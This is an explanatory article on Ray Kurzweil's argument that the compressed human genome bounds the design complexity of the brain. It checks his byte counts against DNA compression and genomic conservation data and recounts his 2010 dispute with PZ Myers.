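# The genome information argument: how much design a brain requires

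## The argument and the ideas it depends on

The genome information argument is an attempt to set an upper limit on how much design a human brain requires. The human genome, meaning a person's complete DNA sequence, would fit in less than a gigabyte of computer storage, whereas a bare list of the connections in one adult brain would take up several hundred thousand times as much space. According to the argument, because brains grow from genomes, the brain's basic design must be compact, and software of comparable ability need not be hopelessly large. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and technology forecaster, published a version of the argument in 2001 and was still defending it in 2010. Biologists and programmers have argued about it since, and some neuroscientists now draw a different conclusion from the same numbers.

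### The software objection

Kurzweil was answering an objection about software. Around 2000, forecasts of machine intelligence relied on Moore's law, the trend by which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. If the trend held, a cheap computer would eventually match the raw processing power of a brain. But it would still need the right program to be intelligent, and it was far from obvious that anyone could write one.

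Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and a pioneer of virtual reality, made this point in *One Half a Manifesto*, an essay on the website Edge. Lanier thought that the basic techniques for making software had not kept up with hardware. He called large programs brittle because they break before they bend. Old code also accumulates in them until every change causes trouble somewhere else. For example, ten years earlier his laptop had needed about an hour to index its files for searching. His new laptop was far faster but needed all night, because it held far more data and the work of indexing grows faster than the data does. Lanier saw no evidence that Moore's law was steep enough to overcome such problems without new ideas that nobody could foresee.

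A cruder form of the complaint is that a simulation of the brain would take a quadrillion lines of code. Kurzweil attributed this claim to the science writer John Horgan in a 2010 talk, according to notes that the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) published. A million programmers, each writing ten thousand lines a year, would need a hundred thousand years to finish.

In his reply to Lanier, *One Half of an Argument* (2001), Kurzweil agreed that sufficient hardware is necessary for human-level machine intelligence but not enough by itself. He expected a thousand dollars' worth of computing to match the brain's capacity by 2020, and he expected the software to take about ten years more. But he argued, based on the genome, that the software did not have to be enormous.

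### The argument in five steps

Kurzweil did not lay the argument out formally. Spelled out, it goes like this:

1. The human genome holds about 775 million bytes of information.
2. Much of the sequence is repetitive, so lossless compression (rewriting data in less space in such a way that the original can be recovered exactly) reduces it to fewer bytes.
3. Only part of that compressed information concerns the brain; the rest concerns livers, bones and everything else in the body.
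4. Little other design information enters the developing brain from outside the genome.
5. So a program about as large as the brain's share of the compressed genome could specify a system equivalent to the brain, as the brain is before experience shapes it.

The first three steps are a calculation, and Kurzweil gave different values for the later figures on different occasions. The claim that little of the design comes from outside the genome usually gets only a phrase. In the 2010 version, as recounted in Gizmodo's *Ray Kurzweil does not understand the brain*, he explains that "the design of the brain is in the genome" and moves straight on to the byte count. The conclusion then applies a fact about biology to computing, which requires some mathematics.

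### Base pairs and bytes

DNA is a long molecule in the shape of a twisted ladder. Each rung is a base pair with one of four values, which biologists write as A, C, G and T. A bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely options, so a choice among four takes two bits.

*The first gapless, reference-quality, fully annotated genome* reports a sequence of 3,099,707,698 base pairs from one Southern Han Chinese individual, including both the X and Y chromosomes. At two bits per base pair, that is about 6.2 billion bits, or 775 million bytes, slightly more than an ordinary compact disc holds.

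Most cells in the body carry two sets of DNA, one from each parent. The calculation counts one set because the other is nearly a copy. Taylor, Eizenga and colleagues (2024) write in *Beyond the Human Genome Project* that more than 99% of positions should match when geneticists line up one person's DNA against the standard human sequence. Two bits per base pair is a maximum, and a stretch of DNA that repeats another adds little information. One short sequence, Alu, recurs hundreds of thousands of times, and repetition like this makes the compression in the argument possible.

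### From DNA to a wired brain

A gene is a stretch of DNA that a cell copies and, in most cases relevant here, uses as instructions for building a protein. *The complete sequence of a human genome* reports 19,969 protein-coding genes. Some DNA outside the protein-coding parts works as switches that control when and in which cells a gene is active. *An expanded registry of candidate cis-regulatory elements* (2026) lists 2.37 million candidate switches. A nerve cell and a liver cell contain practically the same DNA, but they differ because different genes are active in them.

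Some genes make proteins that turn other genes on or off, so switching on one gene can affect many others. The psychologist Gary Marcus, in *What Is Your Question?* (2002), gives the example of the gene pax-6. Its protein acts on other genes, whose proteins act on still others, in a cascade of some 2,500 genes that builds an eye. When the Swiss biologist Walter Gehring artificially triggered pax-6 on a fruit fly's antenna, the fly grew an extra eye there. Triggering pax-6 was enough because the fly's cells could already carry out the rest of the process.

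Brains develop by the same sort of process. Cells divide, migrate, and turn into particular types of neuron, the cells that carry the brain's signals. Each neuron then grows fibres, which follow chemical cues from other cells towards their targets and form synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another. No cell contains a description of the finished brain. Marcus, borrowing a comparison from the biologist Richard Dawkins, says that DNA is more like a recipe than a blueprint.

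The complete list of connections between the neurons of a brain is its connectome. The physicist Michael Nielsen gives the usual round numbers for a human brain in *Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?*, an appendix to his online textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*: about 100 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections. Identifying one neuron among 100 billion takes about 37 bits, because 37 yes-or-no choices distinguish some 137 billion possibilities. A list that goes through the neurons in order and names the neurons each one connects to therefore needs 37 bits for each of 100 trillion connections. That is about 3.7 quadrillion bits, or about 600,000 times the size of the genome. This list leaves out the strength of each connection. Nielsen allows ten numbers per connection and arrives at 70 quadrillion bits, about eleven million times the size of the genome.

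The genome therefore cannot contain a list of the brain's connections. Kurzweil says it specifies processes that start with a good deal of randomness in the wiring and then organise themselves, so the brain ends up containing far more information than the genome.

### Description length

Mathematicians have an exact measure of how short the instructions for a large result can be. The description length of a thing, also called its Kolmogorov complexity after the Russian mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov, is the size of the shortest program that produces it on a given machine. The number varies somewhat from one machine to another. The program's running time and memory use don't matter. Gregory Chaitin, one of the theory's founders, writes in *The Limits of Reason* (2006) that "just the length of the program in bits counts."

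Take this line of code in the programming language Python:

`print("0123456789" * 100000)`

A program 28 characters long can print a million digits if the digits follow a simple pattern. Now suppose that someone rolls a ten-sided die a million times and writes down the results. This list has no pattern for a program to exploit, so the shortest program that prints it will almost certainly have to contain the whole list, plus an instruction to print it. Even packed as tightly as possible, the list takes about 415,000 bytes.

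The "almost certainly" follows from counting. There are 2<sup>n</sup> strings of n bits but fewer than 2<sup>n−10</sup> programs shorter than n−10 bits, and each program prints at most one string. So fewer than one string in a thousand has a description more than ten bits shorter than itself.

It is hard to tell by looking at something whether it has a short description. The digits of pi look as patternless as the rolls of a die, yet a short program can compute as many of them as anyone likes. There is no general method for finding out, either. The obvious one is to try every program, starting with the shortest. Leonid Levin's lecture notes, *Fundamentals of Computing* (2020), explain that this fails because some programs never stop, and no procedure can reliably tell which ones. In practice, people can only establish upper limits. A program that produces something shows that its description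 length is at most the size of that program, but a shorter program may always turn up.

Kurzweil's argument sets an upper limit in this way. The genome serves as the program, the growing embryo is the machine that runs it, and the brain is the output. Because the program is small, the brain's design has a short description, however intricate the brain looks.

### Length, output, running time and search

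Much of the later disagreement over the argument comes from confusing four things: the length of a description, the size of what it produces, the computation needed to run it, and the difficulty of finding it. A puzzle called the Busy Beaver game shows how much these can differ.

The game concerns Turing machines, which are idealised computers that read and write symbols on a tape by following a small table of rules. A machine with five internal states and two symbols has a table of ten entries. There are 21 ways to fill in each entry, so there are 21<sup>10</sup> such machines, or about 16.7 trillion. Identifying any one of them takes 44 bits, less than a text file uses to store the word "genome".

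One of these machines starts on a blank tape, runs for 47,176,870 steps, and stops with 4,098 ones on the tape. No other five-state machine runs longer and still stops. A modern computer can simulate it easily, but identifying the 44 bits that specify it took decades. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes the search. The winning machine in a 1983 competition in Dortmund ran for 134,467 steps. Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock discovered the 47-million-step machine in 1989, but for the next 35 years nobody could rule out one that ran longer before stopping. In 2024 an online collaboration, many of whose members were amateurs, produced a computer-checked proof that there is none.

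In *Complexity in the Universe*, Charles Bennett, a researcher at IBM, proposes a measure of running time called logical depth, which is roughly the number of computing steps in an object's plausible history. A million zeros are shallow, because a short program prints them quickly. A million coin tosses are also shallow, because the program that prints them is long but only copies them out. The second million digits of pi may well be deep, because the short program Bennett describes has to compute the first million before it reaches them, though nobody has proved that no quick method exists. A brain might similarly have a short description that takes an immense amount of computation to unfold.

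The five steps of the genome argument concern only length. The claim that a brain simulation would need a quadrillion lines of code is also about length, so the argument is a direct reply to it. Lanier worried partly about length, but at least as much about whether people can find large, reliable programs at all.

### Innate design and learned content

In this argument, the short program describes only the brain's innate design, meaning its structure and learning rules as they would be before experience shapes them. An adult brain also contains learned content, such as a language, a trade and the faces of friends, which experience adds during life and which is not in DNA.

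Marcus describes an experiment that separates what birds inherit from what they learn. Indigo buntings navigate by the stars, and the Cornell ecologist Stephen Emlen raised three groups of them in a planetarium. Birds that never saw any stars later oriented themselves at random, while birds that grew up under a normal sky oriented themselves normally. The third group grew up under a false sky that turned around the star Betelgeuse, and these birds behaved as though Betelgeuse marked north. Buntings evidently inherit a way of finding the point around which the sky turns, rather than a star map, and have to learn from the sky where that point is.

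Innate design can therefore include much more than a general capacity to learn. Marcus mentions that newborn babies can tell Dutch from Japanese, and takes this and similar findings as evidence that much of the brain's fine circuitry is in place before birth. In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil wrote that only the brain's initial design comes from the compact program, and that a person's connections then reorganise themselves to represent the world as she encounters it. A machine built to that design would begin with roughly what an infant has, and would still need to learn from experience.

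## 2001 to 2010: Kurzweil's calculation, checked against later measurements

Kurzweil repeated the argument for ten years but kept changing its central number, the size of the genome after compression. He always started from an uncompressed size of about 800 million bytes, which is three billion base pairs at two bits each, rounded up. His compressed figure was 23 million bytes in 2001, 12 million in 2002, between 30 and 100 million in 2005, and 50 million in 2010. Later measurements show that none of these can be a compressed size in the ordinary sense, though the larger ones are close to a different quantity that matters more to the argument.

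### The versions and whom they answered

The figure of 23 million bytes comes from Kurzweil's reply to Lanier, where he described it as the useful information left after removing the redundancies. This version assigns all of it to the brain, with no deduction for the rest of the body. Kurzweil answered the charge that large programs are brittle by saying that the software that lands airplanes is complex and hardly ever fails, and that a program equivalent to the brain need not be dramatically more complex than existing software. Methods such as neural networks organise themselves, so their behaviour can become intricate without a programmer writing out every rule.

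Kurzweil repeats the figure of 23 million bytes in Edge's *The Intelligent Universe*, the text of a talk from 2002, and credits it to "routine data compression" at a ratio of about 30 to 1. (Reaching 23 million would take a ratio of 35 to 1, since 30 to 1 gives 27 million.) He also warns against the opposite error of supposing that the brain runs on a few simple ideas and that a very simple machine would be enough. He considers the brain's complexity real but manageable.

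Also in 2002, Kurzweil wrote in *Partisan Review* that a genome of only 12 million bytes specifies the brain. His article, *The Ascendance of Science and Technology*, was for readers who no longer doubted that fast computers would arrive but still doubted the software. He mentioned the redundancies in DNA but did not show how he calculated the new figure.

Kurzweil gave the details of his calculation in his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). In its fourth chapter, *Achieving the Software of Human Intelligence*, he puts the compressed genome at 30 to 100 million bytes and assigns "slightly more than half" of the information to the initial state of the brain. In another chapter, reprinted on the web page *Responses to contrarianism in AI (luddites, pessimists, and victims of negativity bias)*, he uses the same range against critics who say that real neurons are too complicated to simulate.

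Kurzweil derives the range in two ways in an endnote. One starts from the whole sequence and uses a 2001 paper by Hisahiko Sato and colleagues, which he cites for the claim that standard compression can shrink genetic data by 90% without loss. That reduces 800 million bytes to 80 million. He then argues that the DNA outside the genes probably does its job wastefully, so a shorter program could do the same job. He had no way to measure this further saving, so he guessed at it to get the lower end of his range.

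The other derivation starts from the genes:

- 26,000 protein-coding genes at 3,000 bases each make 78 million bases, or about 20 million bytes.
- Cells read these bases in groups of three. There are 64 possible groups but only 21 meanings (20 amino acids and a stop signal), so a group needs about 4.4 bits instead of 6. This brings the total to about 15 million bytes.
- Ordinary compression of repeats brings it to perhaps 12 million.
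- The DNA that controls the genes must be added. Kurzweil assumed that it holds about as much information as the genes do, which gives 24 million bytes.

These results are close to the earlier figures of 12 and 23 million. Kurzweil may have been counting genes all along, although in 2001 and 2002 he mentioned only redundancy.

In later talks, Kurzweil used the book's argument against other opponents. Kurzweil (2006) responded to the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who wondered whether any brain might be slightly too simple to understand itself, since a cleverer brain would also be more complex. Kurzweil cited the estimate of 30 to 100 million bytes to argue that the design is much simpler than it appears, so people can understand it. Kurzweil (2007) raised the bottom of the range, giving 50 to 100 million bytes, and attributed the figures to lossless compression together with "knowledge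 of the structure of the genome".

In 2010 Kurzweil began to count in lines of code. According to the IEET notes on his talk that June, he answered Horgan's figure of a quadrillion lines with half a million at most. At the Singularity Summit in August he gave the figure as a million, in response to the criticism that the brain is too complicated, or too magical, to reproduce. Ganapati's *Reverse-Engineering of Human Brain Likely by 2020* reports his reasoning that the genome's 800 million bytes compress without loss to 50 million, that about half of those describe the brain, and that the resulting 25 million bytes make a million lines. The neuroscientist Terry Sejnowski of the Salk Institute agreed that a million lines might be enough. The biologist PZ Myers emphatically disagreed, and his quarrel with Kurzweil made this the best-known version of the calculation.

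In February 2007 Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, made a guess similar to Kurzweil's at the annual meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science. *Google and AI* (Modha, 2007) reports that Page estimated human DNA at about 600 megabytes compressed and inferred that the brain's algorithms are probably not that complicated. A listener's transcript in the online discussion *Google Founder* adds that Page compared DNA with operating systems such as Linux and Windows, which he said were larger. He expected AI to come more from a great deal of computation than from clever algorithms. His figure was twelve times Kurzweil's 50 million bytes, but he drew much the same conclusion.

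### How a small genome was supposed to build a large brain

Kurzweil had two illustrations of how so little information could produce so much wiring. His favourite was the Mandelbrot set, a shape whose outline shows new detail at every magnification. A picture of it can fill billions of bytes, but by his count its formula is six letters long. In 2007 he compared the genome to the description of a "recursive probabilistic fractal" and the brain to the fractal itself.

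Kurzweil's biological example was the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps coordinate movement and contains more than half of the brain's neurons. In his account, the genome specifies four types of neuron and one way of arranging them into a module, which is repeated some ten billion times with a little random variation in each. The remaining detail comes from experience, as a child learns to walk, talk and catch a ball. He estimated the genetic instructions at a few thousand bytes in 2006 and a few tens of thousands in 2007.

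The two illustrations differ in that the Mandelbrot formula fixes every point, leaving nothing to chance. But if chance decides which of two neurons a fibre reaches, the result contains a bit of information that was not in the genome, and ten billion such choices have no pattern. They can be left out of the genome's design only if a different set of random choices would have produced a brain that works equally well.

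Kurzweil had some reason to believe this. Identical twins grow from the same genome, and their brains differ in fine detail, yet both brains work. His byte counts for the cerebellum are harder to accept. A gene of 3,000 bases takes up 750 bytes, so "a few thousand bytes" is the size of the few genes he said controlled the wiring. But those genes can control it only inside cells that already function as neurons, which requires thousands of other genes.

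### Whether the genome compresses to 50 million bytes

Programs that compress DNA predict each base by assigning a probability to each of the four letters, based on the sequence so far. The program then encodes the actual letter in −log<sub>2</sub> p bits, where p is the probability it gave that letter. Where there is no pattern to use, each letter gets a probability of one quarter and takes two bits. A letter that the program correctly predicted with high confidence takes almost no bits, but if it confidently predicted the wrong letter, the actual one takes more than two.

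In *JARVIS3*, Sousa, Pinho and Pratas (2024) describe a program of this kind that handles repeats with particular care. When the latest dozen or so bases match an earlier stretch, the program predicts that the bases that follow will match too. After h correct predictions and m wrong ones, it gives the next match a probability of (h + 1)/(h + m + 2) and divides the remainder equally among the other three bases. After 98 correct predictions and no wrong ones, the next match has a probability of 99% and takes about a seventieth of a bit to encode, so long, exact repeats add very little to the compressed size.

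Most repeats in human DNA are old, however, and copies that were once identical have since picked up separate mutations. Suppose 15 bases in every hundred now differ from the original. A matching base then takes about a quarter of a bit to encode, and a mismatched base takes more than four bits. The average is about 0.85 bits per base, over two fifths of the uncompressed size. If the differences are random, no better program can encode them in fewer bits.

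Alu, the repeat Kurzweil always cited, makes up too little of the genome to account for the compression he claimed. It is about 300 bases long, so his count of 300,000 copies amounts to 3% of the genome. Later counts exceed a million copies, or about a tenth of the genome, but deleting them all would save about 78 million of the 775 million bytes. Recognisable repeats of all kinds make up roughly half of the sequence. If they all compressed to nothing, almost 400 million bytes would remain.

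Actual results are less favourable than that. Matsumoto, Sadakane and Imai (2000), in *Biological Sequence Compression Algorithms*, had already noted, a year before the reply to Lanier, that standard programs such as gzip cannot compress DNA at all and only make it larger. Specialised programs do better. Silva, Pratas and Pinho (2020), in *Efficient DNA sequence compression with neural networks*, ran three of them on a whole human genome:

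| Program | Compressed human genome |
|---|---|
| NAF | 634 million bytes |
| GeCo2 | 580 million bytes |
| GeCo3 | 561 million bytes |

JARVIS3 later compressed the complete human sequence to about 539 million bytes, the best result up to that time. This is about 1.4 bits per base, some 30% less than plain two-bit storage. Researchers have written more than forty specialised DNA compressors since 1993, and the 2024 record was only about 4 million bytes smaller than the previous one. Compressing the genome to 50 million bytes would require 0.13 bits per base, and compressing it to 23 million would require 0.06. Page's figure of 600 megabytes was close to the truth, although it had sounded careless next to Kurzweil's calculation.

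Kurzweil's 90% was too high, possibly because he counted the same saving twice. The endnote gives no baseline for the figure, and the choice of baseline makes a large difference. DNA databases often store sequences as text, with one byte per letter. Packing four letters into each byte saves 75% without using any patterns in the sequence, and even the JARVIS3 result is a reduction of more than 80% from such a text file. But Kurzweil applied his 90% to 800 million bytes, a total that already assumes two bits per base.

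Other very small figures for the genome count only the differences between one person's DNA and a standard reference sequence. *Is your brain more complicated than your fridge?*, a blog post that makes its own version of the genome argument, mentions that one person's DNA fits into about 4 megabytes, which is true only of these differences. Reading the file also requires the reference, so its small size reflects how alike people are, not how much information it takes to specify a person.

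A much shorter file, even one of 50 million bytes, is unlikely, though as with any description length, nobody can strictly rule one out. If most of the genome is free to mutate without consequence, it has been accumulating random changes for millions of years, and random changes do not compress. A lossless copy has to preserve them all, so its size does not measure how much design a brain requires. It includes accidents that make no difference to the organism.

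### How much of the sequence matters

The functional fraction of the genome is the share whose exact sequence matters. Geneticists have tried to measure it in two main ways, and the estimates differ by a factor of about eight.

One way to estimate how much of the genome is functional is to look for biochemical activity. ENCODE, a large international project to catalogue the working parts of human DNA, examined 147 cell types and recorded which stretches of DNA were copied into RNA, which had proteins attached, and which carried chemical marks typical of active DNA. *An integrated encyclopedia of DNA elements in the human genome* (2012) reported that 80.4% of the genome showed at least one of these signs of activity in at least one cell type. If all of that DNA is counted as functional, it amounts to about 620 million bytes.

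Without a comparison to random DNA, biochemical activity is weak evidence that a sequence matters. Proteins that bind DNA recognise short sequences, which turn up by chance all over a genome of three billion bases. In 2013 the biologist Sean Eddy proposed a thought experiment in which researchers put a few million bases of random, synthetic DNA into a human cell and run the same tests for activity. He expected much of it to show activity too, though nothing in it has a purpose. The same difficulty arises with onions, whose genome is about five times the size of a human's.

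The other way is to see what evolution has preserved. Mutations occur throughout the genome, but natural selection removes many of those that fall where the sequence matters, because the animals that carry them leave fewer descendants. A stretch of DNA that has changed more slowly than its surroundings therefore probably has a function. In *8.2% of the Human Genome Is Constrained* (2014), Chris Rands and colleagues applied this reasoning to missing and inserted bases. Without selection, these changes fall at random, and the lengths of the unbroken stretches between them follow a predictable distribution. An excess of long stretches shows that selection has removed some of the changes. They estimated that selection preserves 8.2% of the genome, about 64 million bytes, with a range of 7.1% to 9.2%. Only 2.2% had stayed under selection in both humans and mice since the two lineages separated,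 so the functional parts of genomes evidently change over time.

The Zoonomia project later allowed a finer test by comparing 240 species of mammal. Matthew Christmas, Irene Kaplow and colleagues estimated in *Evolutionary constraint and innovation across hundreds of placental mammals* (2023) that selection has preserved at least 332 million human bases, which is 10.7% of the genome, or 83 million bytes. The blog post about the fridge uses a somewhat wider estimate from the geneticist Dan Graur and colleagues (2013), in which less than 2% of human DNA codes for proteins and another 3% to 13% has changed unusually slowly. The post's author takes 10% to 15% as the most that matters, which gives 75 to 115 million bytes.

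The conservation estimates fall between about 60 and 115 million bytes, so Kurzweil's range of 50 to 100 million looks reasonable, but his reasoning was wrong. An engineer could replace roughly 90 per cent of the genome with other letters, but lossless compression can remove far less than that.

There are errors in both directions here. Comparing species can miss DNA that acquired its function recently, which might include some of what makes human brains distinctive. In the other direction, few preserved bases carry a full two bits, because the third base in a group of three often makes no difference to the protein, and a switch may work with any of several similar sequences. Kurzweil's 27% saving for synonymous groups belongs with this second correction, because it discards distinctions between equivalent sequences that lossless compression must preserve.

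Some of the discarded nine tenths may matter in a way that evolution's record doesn't show, by keeping other pieces of DNA a suitable distance apart. But an instruction to insert five thousand arbitrary bases takes only a few bytes, and so does one for a much longer stretch. Pufferfish are further evidence that the discarded DNA adds little to the design. Their genome has about 400 million base pairs, an eighth of the human total, and takes up only 100 million bytes uncompressed. They still have roughly as many genes as people do, and grow a brain, eyes and the other usual organs of a vertebrate.

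Kurzweil's second estimate, based on genes, agrees less well with later measurements. His gene count was a little high. With the 19,969 genes in the complete human sequence and his other assumptions unchanged, the coding part comes to 15 million bytes, or 11 million once synonymous groups are merged. The larger problem is his guess that the controlling DNA only doubles this amount. Protein-coding sequence makes up less than 2% of the genome, while selection protects 8% to 11%, so there is several times as much protected DNA outside the coding parts as inside them. Each base there may carry less information, but 24 million bytes is probably too low.

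### The brain's half

Kurzweil attributed half of the total to the brain without explaining why. The most obvious check is to count the genes that brain cells use. The Human Protein Atlas, a Swedish-led project that maps gene activity organ by organ, detects more than four fifths of all protein-coding genes in the brain, but only about 13% are markedly more active there than in other organs.

Neither number is the brain's share of the design, because most of these genes work in several places. Neurons and liver cells both need to copy their DNA, burn sugar and build membranes. Even specialised genes tend to have more than one job. Pax-6, the gene that can start an eye on a fly's antenna, also helps to form the human forebrain and the hormone-producing cells of the pancreas, so it is unclear whether it belongs to the brain's half.

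The brain's share of the genome depends on what one is trying to specify. Describing a brain from nothing would require every gene that brain cells use, including those shared with other organs, which is over 80% of all genes. If the body's other organs were already fully described, only the additions for the brain would be needed, perhaps 13%. Kurzweil's half lies between the two, and no fact would make it right or wrong. Gene counts are also only a rough measure of information, since much of the information is in the switches, and one gene may have many switches that serve different organs.

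For software, even the lower figure may be too high. Much of the genetic information in neurons serves to keep them alive, and a program doesn't have to digest sugar or repair membranes. The fridge post suggests that a minimal algorithm for human intelligence could plausibly be about ten times smaller than the relevant DNA. But someone would first have to work out which parts of a neuron's chemistry do the computing and which only keep the cell alive, and gene counts don't help with that.

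### A million lines of code

Dividing 25 million bytes by a million lines gives 25 bytes a line, which is short but not absurd. The Python program in the previous section that prints a million digits is 28 bytes long. The June version, with half a million lines, implies 50 bytes a line if the total was the same.

The 25 million bytes are supposed to be compressed information, but the lines of code are ordinary program text, which is full of repeated words and blank space. Common compressors shrink program text to a quarter of its size or less, so 25 million compressed bytes correspond to at least 100 million bytes of ordinary code, or at least four million lines at Kurzweil's rate. That is a large piece of software, but companies maintain larger ones.

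None of this supports the claim of a quadrillion lines that Kurzweil was answering. If he had made no deductions and had counted the whole uncompressed genome at 25 bytes a line, including junk DNA and the genes for organs such as the liver, he would have arrived at 31 million lines. A quadrillion is about 32 million times that. His reply to Horgan didn't need the compression, the half allotted to the brain or any of the other contested steps, and he might have faced fewer objections if he had left them out.

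### What selection can put into a genome

A different approach estimates how much information evolution could have added to human DNA in the time available. Selection acts through death and failure to reproduce. A species can survive only so much of either in each generation, which seems to limit how fast selection can add information to its genome.

The Japanese geneticist Motoo Kimura quantified this in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* (1961). Suppose a useful variant of a gene starts in a fraction p of the population and spreads until everyone has it. Selection has then picked out something that had probability p, which amounts to log<sub>2</sub>(1/p) bits. Spreading the variant also requires a certain number of deaths, which grows with the same logarithm. Assuming a plausible number of deaths, Kimura calculated that a species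 gains about 0.29 bits per generation. Over the 500 million years since the Cambrian period, when most of the major animal groups appeared, this comes to roughly 100 million bits, or 12.5 million bytes. The figure excludes what evolved earlier, including the machinery of the cell.

*Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, estimates how much DNA selection can maintain against copying errors. It assumes an error rate of about one in 100 million per base in each generation. If selection can supply one bit per generation, it can repair about one error per generation, and so protect at most about 100 million bases. In a longer sequence, errors would arise faster than selection could remove them. At two bits per base, the ceiling is 25 million bytes. Yudkowsky concluded that nearly all the DNA that looks like junk really is junk.

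Selection has evidently preserved two and a half to three times as many bases of DNA as the limit seems to allow. Part of the gap may be a matter of definition, because the limit applies to information, and the number of meaningful bases can grow faster than the information in them. *Surely the cumulative power of natural selection is beyond human intelligence?*, an online discussion of the same limit, gives the example of a gene that is copied whole and then changes a little. This produces two useful proteins and twice as many meaningful bases, but requires much less than twice the information.

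But the assumption of one bit per generation is doubtful for animals that reproduce sexually. The physicist David MacKay examined it with a simple model in his textbook *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms* (2003). In the model, a genome is a string of G bits, each good or bad, and the half of the offspring with the most good bits survives each generation. If the offspring are mutated copies of a single parent, the population gains at most about one bit per generation. If two parents mix their genomes, the offspring vary much more. Some inherit good bits from both parents and others inherit the bad ones, so a single death can remove many bad bits. The gain is then roughly the square root of G, which for 100 million bits is about 10,000 bits per generation instead of one. The error rate that a genome can tolerate also rises, from roughly 1/G to roughly 1/√G, and the ceiling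 of 100 million bases disappears.

MacKay's model assumes that every bit contributes separately to survival, which real genes don't do. Michal Hledík, Nick Barton and Gašper Tkačik found a more general limit in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* (2022). They measured information by how far selection pushes a population away from the state it would drift into by chance. Under any pattern of mutation, mating and selection, this information cannot accumulate faster than the population size multiplied by the cost of selection. The amount of selection needed to keep information depends on how the genome stores it. Fixing one particular base firmly takes much more selection than maintaining a bit spread thinly over many bases, as in traits such as height that depend on thousands of genes.

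A limit that grows with the population does not give a single number of megabytes. Kimura's 12.5 million bytes and Yudkowsky's 25 million are suggestive because they are close to Kurzweil's earliest figures, but both depend on assumptions that later work has relaxed. The comparisons between species are better evidence for how much of the genome matters, because they show what selection has kept.

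### Figures that can be defended

The table compares Kurzweil's 2010 figures with the ranges that the later measurements support. Readers who distrust the conservation estimates can instead use the size of the smallest lossless compression of the genome, which doesn't depend on any biological judgement about which DNA matters.

| Quantity | Kurzweil, 2010 | Lower figure | Upper figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
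| Genome at two bits per base | 800 million bytes | 775 million | 775 million | Complete sequence |
| Genome after lossless compression | 50 million bytes | Unknown | 539 million | JARVIS3; nobody can prove a lower limit near it |
| DNA whose sequence matters | Not separated from compression | 64 million bytes | 115 million bytes | 8.2% to 15% of the genome |
| Brain's share of that DNA | 25 million bytes | 8 million | 95 million | 13% of the lower figure above; just over 80% of the upper |
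| Lines of code at 25 bytes a line | 1 million | 0.3 million | 4 million | Brain's share, with no allowance for compressing program text |

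## August 2010: the dispute between Kurzweil and PZ Myers

Kurzweil presented the million-line version of his argument at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco on Saturday, 14 August 2010. Over the next nine days PZ Myers, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, Morris, attacked it twice, Kurzweil published an open letter in reply, and the neurologist Steven Novella assessed both sides. Much of the quarrel was about working out the brain's design by reading DNA, which Kurzweil had never proposed, but some of Myers's arguments also apply to what Kurzweil did say.

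### From the talk to the rebuttals

Myers was not at the talk and was responding to a report by Priya Ganapati in *Wired*, which Gizmodo reprinted with "2020" in the headline. In Gizmodo's copy, Ganapati wrote that reverse-engineering the brain might be only a decade away, and described the supercomputer needed to simulate it. Ganapati then presented the genome arithmetic to explain how a million lines of code might be enough for the simulation. A reader could easily conclude that Kurzweil meant to turn DNA into a program and run it on the supercomputer.

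In a post on 17 August, which Gizmodo reprinted, Myers wrote that Kurzweil expected to have software simulating every function of the brain within a decade. He singled out the sentence "The design of the brain is in the genome" and called it utterly false. The science writer John Rennie had been preparing his own rebuttal, but he thought Myers had done it far better and quoted him instead in *How to Build a Brain Wrong* (Rennie, 2010).

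Rennie also quoted the *Wired* report, but his quotation says the achievement is "just two decades away". The next day, *Kurzweil vs. Myers* (2010), a discussion on the website MetaFilter, linked to the report under a title that gives the date as 2030. *Wired* had apparently corrected its text by then, while Gizmodo's copy kept the mistake.

Kurzweil replied on Friday, 20 August. Slashdot's *Ray Kurzweil Responds To PZ Myers* quotes his complaint that Myers had relied on erroneous press reports. Kurzweil said he had told his audience that understanding the brain would take two decades, not one, and would require many kinds of research, from molecular studies of single neurons to scans of their connections. He said he had mentioned the genome only to answer people who thought a comparable system would need trillions of lines of code.

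The evidence supports Kurzweil on both the method and the date. In *The Power of Hierarchical Thinking*, a talk from two months earlier that survives in a rough transcript, he gave the date as 2029. He considered this conservative because the head of the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate brain tissue, was promising a simulated human cortex by 2018. O'Keefe (2013) quotes him in the *Fortune* interview *Can we reverse-engineer the brain?* as having "consistently said 2029". On the method, even Gizmodo's copy of the report quotes Kurzweil as saying, in a remark Myers left out, that the real aim was to understand how the brain operates, not necessarily to build a grand simulation.

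Still, Kurzweil was partly responsible for the dispute. According to the IEET notes on his June talk, he said that the genome encodes everything in the human brain, which, taken literally, would include memories.

Myers published a second post on 21 August, and Novella (2010) assessed the dispute on 23 August in *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity*. Novella thought Myers was too harsh and gave Kurzweil credit for some of his points about technology, but his view of how brains develop was closer to Myers's. All three men thought it was possible in principle to build an artificial brain. Myers had added a note to his first post to say so, because some readers thought he was claiming the opposite.

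### Exponential growth without a starting point

In *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain*, Myers replied to the correction about two decades by saying that he didn't care and had never made an issue of the timescale. That isn't quite true, since the note he added to his first post calls the timeline absurd. His better objection, which applies to any date, was that Kurzweil had no measure of how much people already understood about the brain, how much they needed to understand, or how fast they were closing the gap.

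Kurzweil's favourite precedent was the Human Genome Project. In his June talk he recalled that halfway through the project, geneticists had collected only 1% of the sequence, and sceptics thought it had failed. But the amount doubled every year, and seven doublings turn 1% into more than 100%. He could calculate this because geneticists knew the total, about three billion base pairs. Nobody has a comparable total for understanding the brain, so nobody could say whether neuroscience in 2010 was at 1% or a millionth of that.

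Myers compared Kurzweil's reasoning to putting a penny in the bank and expecting to retire on a million dollars in 20 years. A penny growing exponentially needs about 27 doublings to become a million dollars, which takes about 27 years if it doubles every year but more than 600 years at 3% interest.

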